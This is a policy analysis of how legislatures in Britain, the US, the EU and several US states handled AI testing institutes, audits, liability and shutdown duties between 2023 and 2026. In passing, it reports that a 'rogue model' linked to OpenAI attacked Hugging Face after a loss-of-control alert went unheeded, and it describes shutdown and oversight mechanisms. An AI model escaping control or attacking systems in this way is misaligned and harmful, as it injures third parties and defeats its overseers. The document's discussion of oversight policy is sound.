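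The evidence from after the protection was removed is mixed. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the bill now lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). But OpenAI supported the final version, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Supporting a voluntary scheme commits a company to little, and the law takes effect only on January 1, 2027, so nobody yet knows how many developers will volunteer. Illinois was more direct. Its SB 315 requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent audit every year, and OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it. If a legislature can make audits compulsory, it doesn't need to offer developers incentives to cooperate.

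If it can't, it could offer narrower relief. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests so that outside experts can review them. A safe harbour could cover only the dangers the tests addressed, and only while those assumptions held. A certificate for resistance to cyber misuse would then give no protection if the model helped someone make a toxin. The relief could also end when the developer learned of a danger the auditors had missed, though some developers would then avoid looking for such dangers. Another option is to limit punitive damages for certified models without limiting compensation. That would reassure developers who fear a ruinous verdict, but it would also weaken the part of Weil's scheme meant for catastrophes.

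### Auditors who cannot be sued

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would protect the auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI would license independent verification organizations, and large frontier developers would have to hire one to audit them twice a year. The auditors would check whether the developer obeyed the law and had an adequate safety framework. They could refer violations to federal or state prosecutors, and would have to if a catastrophe seemed imminent. A developer that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

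Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the draft would also give the auditors a liability shield. No federal agency could veto a release, so much would depend on the auditors' diligence. They would rely on developers for their fees, and the main penalty for missing a danger would be losing their licence.

This is less harmful than SB 813's original immunity, because victims could probably still sue the developer. The draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but not laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary negligence. But it might displace a state law that made developers strictly liable for accidents during training. In that case, a federal testing law would have removed a structural measure directly, rather than by competing with it for money or attention.

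There is a reasonable case for giving auditors some protection from lawsuits. An auditing firm could never pay for a catastrophe, and if one missed danger could bankrupt it, good firms might stay out of the business. An auditor that had to report an imminent danger might also hesitate if the developer could sue over a false alarm. Protection from developers' suits would make auditors more willing to report bad news, but if the people a model injures couldn't sue either, auditors would have one less reason to look for it. Congress could bar developers from suing over honest reports and let victims recover a limited sum from a careless auditor, perhaps several times its fee. The auditor could insure against that amount and would still lose money by doing a poor job.

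## Government testing institutes and binding law

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, and at the end of 2026 neither has a national law on frontier models. Some critics conclude that the institutes took the place of laws. This substitution claim is narrower than the general argument about crowding out, and easier to check against ministers' stated reasons for delay and parliamentary records.

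Evidence that testing institutes delay binding law would include ministers citing an institute as a reason to wait, governments moving legislative staff or parliamentary time to one, and laws arriving sooner where no institute existed. Such evidence could mislead, because a minister who doesn't want a law will cite whatever is convenient, and a government that has already decided against legislating may found an institute to show that it is doing something.

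### Britain's institute

Ministers at first presented the British institute as an alternative to early legislation. In the October 2023 speech announcing it, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He said the government was instead building its own ability to evaluate models.

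AISI grew out of a taskforce that had started that year with £100 million. By May 2024, it had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested public models for cyber skills, knowledge of chemistry and biology, autonomy and the strength of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), put its technical staff at over a hundred. Within about two years of its founding, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

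AISI's current budget is harder to determine. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the latest Budget put £500 million into a package that covers frontier testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. AISI's share could be a small part of either sum.

AISI sees unreleased models only if developers agree. In 2024, a House of Commons committee was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to get some of the models companies had promised to share, Computer Weekly reported. One of the Sunak government's conditions for passing a law, quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, was that ministers were not "sufficiently confident that voluntary measures would be implemented effectively". If developers were holding models back, that condition was arguably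 met. The government lost the July 2024 election before it had to decide whether to legislate.

### The bill that Labour promised

The new Labour government had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said in February 2024 that a statutory code would make companies share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for legislation, mentioned requirements for these developers but gave no details. That November, Kyle said a bill would follow within a year, making the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and giving AISI more independence from ministers.

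Early in 2025, ministers delayed the bill, reportedly to stay in line with the new Trump administration and to avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June they postponed it by at least another year because they wanted a broader bill that also covered AI and copyright. After a year in office, Labour had not even published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*.

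Jones (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 13, 2026 did not include a standalone AI bill. The speech announced 37 other bills, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains that one of them would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test innovative products, including AI.

By the autumn, Andy Burnham was prime minister, and reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States had increased the pressure for a law. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his reasons, which were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, thought the copyright claim overstated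 the law. Owners of unlicensed material may sue a developer that trains on it, but that is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't address models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain.

On October 12, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government was planning changes to AI security legislation. But when Burnham called for international guardrails on November 30, he named no bill on frontier models. The journalist Shehab Khan (2026) objected that "principles are not laws" in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*.

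On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected even a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). His main worry was that developers might respond to a law by withholding their best models from Britain.

### How much of the delay AISI explains

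The best recent evidence that testing institutes substitute for binding law is a Guardian report, relayed in Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). Officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government created a new regulator. If the report is right, the institute has held back legislation without taking anyone's money or staff. Its access depends on developers' goodwill, so the government could lose that access by passing a law they dislike, a risk that a country without an institute doesn't face.

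But going without a law didn't protect Britain's access either, because that access still depended on the US government's decisions. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

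To reduce the conflict, the Tony Blair Institute had suggested passing a narrow law on frontier safety but keeping AISI out of the regulator's role, so that developers would still trust it as an independent technical body. A developer angry about the law could still stop cooperating with AISI, unless the law made access compulsory.

Reynolds's worry that the whole country could lose access would apply with or without an institute. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union is a partial test of who is right, since it can now restrict models and fine their developers. But it has more than six times Britain's population, so developers have a stronger reason to accept its rules.

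Most of the other reasons for delay have little to do with AISI. Ministers wanted to stay aligned with Washington, promote growth and settle the copyright dispute, and Reynolds said that much of the AI race was about competition between the United States and China. Britain also had three prime ministers in this period, and the changes of government explain some of the lost time, but not why the government that promised the bill in 2024 then postponed it twice. The effect of lobbying is harder to judge, because a minister who already fears losing access to the best models needs little persuading to delay.

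There is also little sign that AISI diverted staff or parliamentary time from the bill. Its technical experts would not have been drafting legislation, and the government found time for other bills, including one that tightens cyber security rules for data centres and essential services. Recent ministers have mostly praised AISI publicly without citing it as a reason to delay the bill. Narayan, quoted by Computer Weekly, welcomed one of its reports for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of policy.

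AISI probably made delay easier, first by giving Sunak an alternative to legislating and later by giving officials early access to models that they wanted to protect. Even without AISI, Britain probably would not have passed the bill. Labour planned to make developers share test data and honour their testing agreements, but the plan never included a compute cap or strict liability. If AISI did displace the bill, then voluntary testing displaced compulsory testing.

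### The American institute and Executive Order 14409

The American institute began in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that writes standards and has no power to regulate. It helped carry out President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and Congress provided up to $10 million for its first budget. The order required some developers to report to the government, but the institute could test models only with the developers' agreement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but kept the institute. That June, his commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presenting the change as a break with regulation.

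The voluntary part of Biden's policy had lasted longer than the compulsory part. That fits the substitution claim, but the election explains it well enough, because Trump had campaigned on repealing the order.

CAISI has since become a less plausible substitute. By November 2026, it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

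The main federal testing scheme is now the voluntary one under Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building has strong enough cyber abilities to be covered. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the 30 days of access for federal evaluators is a maximum, not a mandatory wait. A developer can release its model before the evaluators finish, and they have no right to approve or reject it or to demand changes.

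Commercial pressure may make the scheme less voluntary in practice. Frontier developers sell to federal agencies, defence contractors, banks and hospitals, which may prefer a company that cooperates. But a company could satisfy these customers just by taking part, whatever the evaluators find, particularly if the findings stay secret.

Mingyan Liu, whose criticism of the National Security Agency's double role appeared in the first section, proposes in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory take over the assessment. She argues that these centres have the staff and secure facilities, and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. This would make the tests more credible, but the order still wouldn't let officials block a release.

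The administration formally chose voluntary tests over mandatory licensing, but the likely alternative to the order in June was no order at all. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech*, describes the order as a sharp turn from a hands-off policy and notes that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft order on AI safety.

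Ten days later, despite having a voluntary scheme, the administration imposed export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days. American officials could ask for a test or use export law to shut a product down, but they had no settled procedure in between. Rasser (2026) describes this gap in the title of an essay, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

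### Testing under a binding law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before any country had an AI safety institute, and set up its AI Office in 2024 largely to enforce it. The office can ask a developer for documents. If it still can't tell whether the developer is complying, or needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can also prompt an investigation by issuing an alert. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

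AISI has no such powers, but it may still see more models before release than the AI Office does. The Act doesn't require the office to test every model before release, so the office's strongest powers are most useful when something already looks wrong. Legal access to models also doesn't supply people who know how to test them, so the office has had to buy in expertise. In 2025, the Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for technical help evaluating dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

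The order of events in other places allows a rough comparison:

| Place | Testing body | Law covering advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office, 2024 | Proposed in 2021, adopted in 2024 |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Passed in December 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Passed in May 2025, without penalties |
| Canada | November 2024 | Proposed in 2022, lapsed in January 2025 |
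| Britain | November 2023 | Promised in 2024, never introduced |
| United States | November 2023 | No federal law |
| California and New York | None of their own | Passed in 2025 |

This only partly supports the substitution claim. California and New York legislated without institutes, and Britain and the United States, which founded the earliest ones, have no national law. But South Korea passed its law a month after opening its institute, and the law gives the institute a statutory basis. Japan legislated about 15 months after founding its institute, though its law constrains developers very little. Canada's bill was already more than two years old when its institute opened, and it lapsed because the prime minister suspended Parliament.

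The comparison also can't separate the effect of an institute from a government's reasons for founding one. Britain and the United States both hoped to keep or attract AI companies, which would have made them reluctant to legislate even without an institute. The American states had their own reason to legislate, since Congress had not. In Europe the law created the need for a testing office, so the office's late arrival isn't evidence that institutes delay laws.

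### What institutes give lawmakers

Defenders of institutes say that a state needs expertise before it can regulate well. In his October speech, Narayan compared AISI to Britain's first factory inspectors. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is a good argument against passing laws that nobody can enforce, but it gives little support to an institute without a law. The inspectors got their powers, including the right to enter a mill, from an Act of Parliament, while AISI's staff still need the developer's permission.

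Labour's abandoned bill shows one way an institute can help lawmakers. Kyle planned to make AISI's voluntary agreements compulsory, and those agreements had already established what developers might share and how the state might use it. The bill would have been much harder to draft if nobody in government had ever tested a model.

AISI's record also helped MPs see more clearly what British policy lacked. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, praises the institute but stresses that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when the two disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps, some in testing, such as the lack of a legal right of access to models, and others in structural measures,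 including controls on training and internal use, liability, and a power to halt deployment. Experience with testing seems to have strengthened the case for other rules.

AISI's clearest effect on a government came at the end of November, when it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this. It also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. In a transcript published by Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham says his intervention came partly from AISI, along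 with conversations with developers and other leaders.

The letter helped to move AI safety up the government's agenda. Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. This influence has not produced a statute, and clear cases of a law that followed from an institute's findings are hard to find. The American institute is now less likely to provide such a case, because Congress can't easily use research that the institute no longer publishes.

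The letter's warning about safety methods could also support measures that don't depend on tests. If nobody can show that the methods will work for stronger systems, a government has a reason to limit how fast developers build those systems. Burnham instead offered developers more help with evaluation, and six days later Reynolds ruled out making evaluation compulsory.

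## What legislatures did with each kind of proposal, 2023 to 2026

If testing crowds out structural measures, the changes made to bills during drafting should show it. Sponsors would give up liability or limits on developers to keep the testing provisions, or opponents would cite testing as a reason to drop the other provisions. Successive versions of a bill show which provisions were removed and when, and letters to the sponsors often show who wanted them removed.

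### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which combined several kinds of rule, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol that included tests, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, and required yearly outside audits from 2026. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer was training such a model. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and more for repeat violations. Because these penalties required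 a violation, the bill didn't impose strict liability.

In July 2024, Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. The company preferred that the state hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused, rather than enforce safety practices before anything had gone wrong. An Assembly committee made many of the changes on August 15. It removed a planned state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", and stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before there was harm or an imminent threat. The audits, the shutdown duty and liability after harm stayed in the bill. Anthropic's own policy relied on testing, but it had asked for a weaker regulator and more reliance on liability, which is close to the reverse of what one would expect if the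 crowding-out argument were right.

Both chambers passed the bill that month over the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so neither its testing duties nor its structural ones became law. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and ignored where people would use them, and both objections applied to the whole bill.

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which he introduced in January 2025 with little more than whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing power. That June, experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto recommended more transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation, and in July Wiener added duties along those lines. The July version also required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them in early September. Technology companies had fought similar requirements in other bills as too burdensome.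 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 within days of the cut, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

According to Center Forward (2026), California's law requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who speak up. The largest developers must also follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law has no shutdown duty, no ban on unreasonably risky releases, no checks on customers of computing clusters and no requirement for outside testing. California kept the disclosure requirements but dropped nearly everything that would have constrained developers, including compulsory audits.

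Two weeks later Newsom signed AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI for the harm it did. The plaintiffs in the Hugging Face case are now using the law against OpenAI. The legislature thus passed a modest liability rule in the same session as SB 53, in a separate and much less prominent bill.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. The bill required safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers, and banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to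 $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

Even a law that mostly required disclosure drew heavy opposition. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology investors, made the law's author, Assemblyman Alex Bores, its main target and planned to spend many millions of dollars on advertisements against his run for Congress, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

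In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*), which requires the yearly independent audits that California had cut eight months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. It contains no shutdown duty or new liability, and nobody seems to have given up either in exchange for the audits.

### Europe's abandoned directive

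In Europe, testing appears to have fared better than liability. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make lawsuits over AI easier to win. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so that October.

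The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. A victim would still have had to show that the company was at fault, for example that it had breached a duty in the AI Act meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the breach had probably influenced the system's behaviour, the court would have presumed that it caused that behaviour unless the company proved otherwise. A company that skipped a compulsory test would therefore have been easier to sue. The Commission had designed the directive and the AI Act to work together, so it is hard to argue that one displaced the other.

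Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the directive, blamed pressure from large technology companies for the decision to drop it. Another reason was that the EU had just revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, and some governments and legislators thought this made a second directive unnecessary. The revised law is stricter than the dropped directive because victims don't have to prove fault. The EU adopted it in 2024, within months of the AI Act.

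The abandoned directive would have helped businesses as well as individuals, so a European company in Hugging Face's position now has to rely on national law without the presumption. National governments may fill some of this gap in their own ways. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists a September 2026 Italian decree that implemented liability provisions connected with the AI Act.

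### Congress before the summer of 2026

Congress has passed no testing or structural law for frontier models. In 2025 it mostly debated whether to stop states from passing their own. In May the House approved a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders then tried to put preemption in the annual defence bill and gave up in December. President Trump still warned the states not to regulate AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later they were increasingly doing so.

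On September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Josh Hawley joined Democratic colleagues in introducing two AI bills. One, with Richard Blumenthal, would have required developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The other, led by Richard Durbin, would have let people sue AI companies under product liability law. The shared sponsor and date make the bills close to a controlled comparison of testing and liability proposals, and neither has become law.

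The first broad House proposal of 2026 was the Great American AI Act, the draft with the licensed auditors and their liability shield. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would also have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release on June 4, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner quotes Republican Chip Roy calling preemption a "non-starter" and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complaining that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

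### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; reports of serious incidents |
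| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | A published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | A licensed verifier that assesses the developer continuously |

Registration resembles licensing in that a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without it, but to register, the developer only has to file a statement of ownership and contacts and pay a fee. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1% of what the smallest company in the large-developer tier spends on AI.

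The verifiers have the harder job of judging whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels" of risk reduction. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines these as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and carries a 4% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $40 billion, so the model passes. Applying such a rule requires estimates of both the danger and the benefits, and the developer knows most about each.

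The bill's strongest power, added since the June draft, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. This is a conditional pause, far more credible than a company's promise to pause, but the government would still have to show danger first.

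The bill's rules on catastrophic risk would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, and nobody would have found a risk of that size in OpenAI's test logs in early July. The reporting duty might have done more. Loss of control of a model counts as a serious incident even if it does no damage, and the developer must report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. OpenAI's staff saw the alert of June 27 as no reason to stop. If they had treated it as a sign of lost control, officials would have heard about the problem before the company resumed its cyber tests.

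The compute threshold is flawed because the official in charge may raise it but not lower it. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years, and the bill will then place no obligations on its developer.

The scope of preemption narrowed between June and July, which matters for whether testing laws crowd out structural measures. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development in general, perhaps including strict liability for accidents in training. July's FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what this clause targets. Ordinary liability law would stand.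 On a plain reading, states could also adopt strict liability or a limit on training, because the bill regulates neither. The federal testing law would then replace state testing laws without blocking structural ones.

Reactions were warmer than in June. A policy director at AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing and so has an interest in a law that requires audits, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to a statement collected by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, defended the bill as "not perfect" but able to pass this Congress, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen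 Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan's revisions in November would also allow corrective orders. If officials could issue those without finding that a catastrophe was imminent, the bill would cover many more cases in which a developer has a serious weakness that nobody can yet prove is deadly.

### A shutdown duty returns

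Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI publicly linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and to report incidents and preserve the evidence. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that fines could reach $20 million per violation.

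The duty to have a working switch is structural, since it applies to every covered developer whatever its tests show. SB 1047 contained the same duty in 2024. The power to order a shutdown depends on someone noticing the danger. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack, the government's awkward use of export law against Anthropic's models, and a poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, endorsed the bill as a step in the right direction, so campaigners for strong measures evidently don't always see weaker ones as competitors.

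### The Senate and the companies

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of their own. They were considering a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and a power for the government to block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in court, and the bill would override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from Reuters and says the dispute was over who would run the tests. A duty of care is a form of negligence, so the draft combined testing with liability, much as SB 1047 had. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill as early as mid-September. But that month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and on September 29 the White House and the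 leading companies instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

In October Anthropic circulated its own draft, described in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Registered outside evaluators would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal court that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and that it would kill or badly injure over 50 people, or do $1 billion of damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape. The model would stay in use until the government won its case, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and the developer object afterwards. Anthropic's draft would also have displaced SB 53, which the company had endorsed a year earlier.

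Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the bill could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could forestall stronger regulation while Congress seems unusually open to passing it. This crowding-out argument is persuasive here because the bill's preemption and high threshold for blocking models would outlast that openness. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the preemption and reconsider the thresholds.

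### What the next Congress plans

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the party plans to require independent testing of advanced systems and may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that one House Democrat has already drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers, and that it was announced on the same day as a framework for catastrophic risks from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.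 On November 19, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act.

Any bill that hasn't passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced. The new majority still needs four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. To override a presidential veto, it would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a single AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. In the House, civil liability normally belongs to the Judiciary Committee, while the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Science. A bill covering both testing and liability therefore has to get past more chairs than one covering only testing, and liability could be dropped for that reason even if everyone involved wanted both.

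### Why the stronger provisions failed more often

The table sets out the main proposals, including three that appeared in earlier sections. Outcomes are those known by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Testing and transparency | Structural provisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2021) | Evaluation of the largest models, incident reports | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring | Adopted 2024; model rules enforceable since August 2026 |
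| EU AI Liability Directive (2022) | None | Easier proof in lawsuits | Withdrawn 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2022) | None | Strict liability for defective software | Adopted 2024 |
| Blumenthal and Hawley framework (2023) | Testing before release | Licensing | No law |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety protocols, audits | Shutdown duty, liability, cluster checks | Vetoed September 2024 |
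| California SB 53 (2025) | Published frameworks, incident reports | Whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 316 (2025) | None | No defence that the AI acted alone | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Safety plans, incident reports | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, later cut | Signed December 2025 |
| Hawley's two Senate bills (2025) | Compulsory federal tests | Product liability for AI | No law |
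| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yearly audits | None | Passed May 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Audits twice a year | None | Draft; partly became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Audits, verifiers, incident reports | None without a finding of danger | In committee in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Incident reports | Duty to keep a working shutdown | Introduced |
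| Senate draft (September 2026) | Safety tests | Duty of care | Under negotiation in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Monitoring for dangerous abilities | Ban, moratorium, licensing | Introduced |

Structural provisions did worse than testing provisions, but by less than the critics suggest. Compulsory testing has also often failed. California cut its audit requirement, and Congress has passed no testing law. Provisions requiring developers to publish information passed most easily. The difference between disclosure and constraint may explain which proposals passed better than the difference between testing and structural measures does. Outside audits would then count as constraints, and they failed until Illinois passed them.

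Crowding out explains some of this, most clearly in the case of the RAISE Act. Once California had enacted a weak disclosure law, a governor who wanted a lighter bill could ask for consistency with it, and New York's ban on risky releases was dropped. The Senate campaign shows something similar among advocates. In a letter of September 16, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for, at a minimum, binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluation and the preservation of stronger state laws. The coalition didn't include strict liability or compute caps in these demands, though the institute had called for a moratorium three years earlier. It may have put testing ahead of those measures, or it may have asked only for what it thought a Republican Senate could pass.

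SB 1047 is a poor example of testing crowding out structural measures. The legislature passed both in the same bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Wiener had pursued structural measures alongside testing, and he proposed a more limited bill after the veto. When Newsom asked for a closer look at actual risks, he did use the promise of better evidence against the bill, but he used it against the testing duties too.

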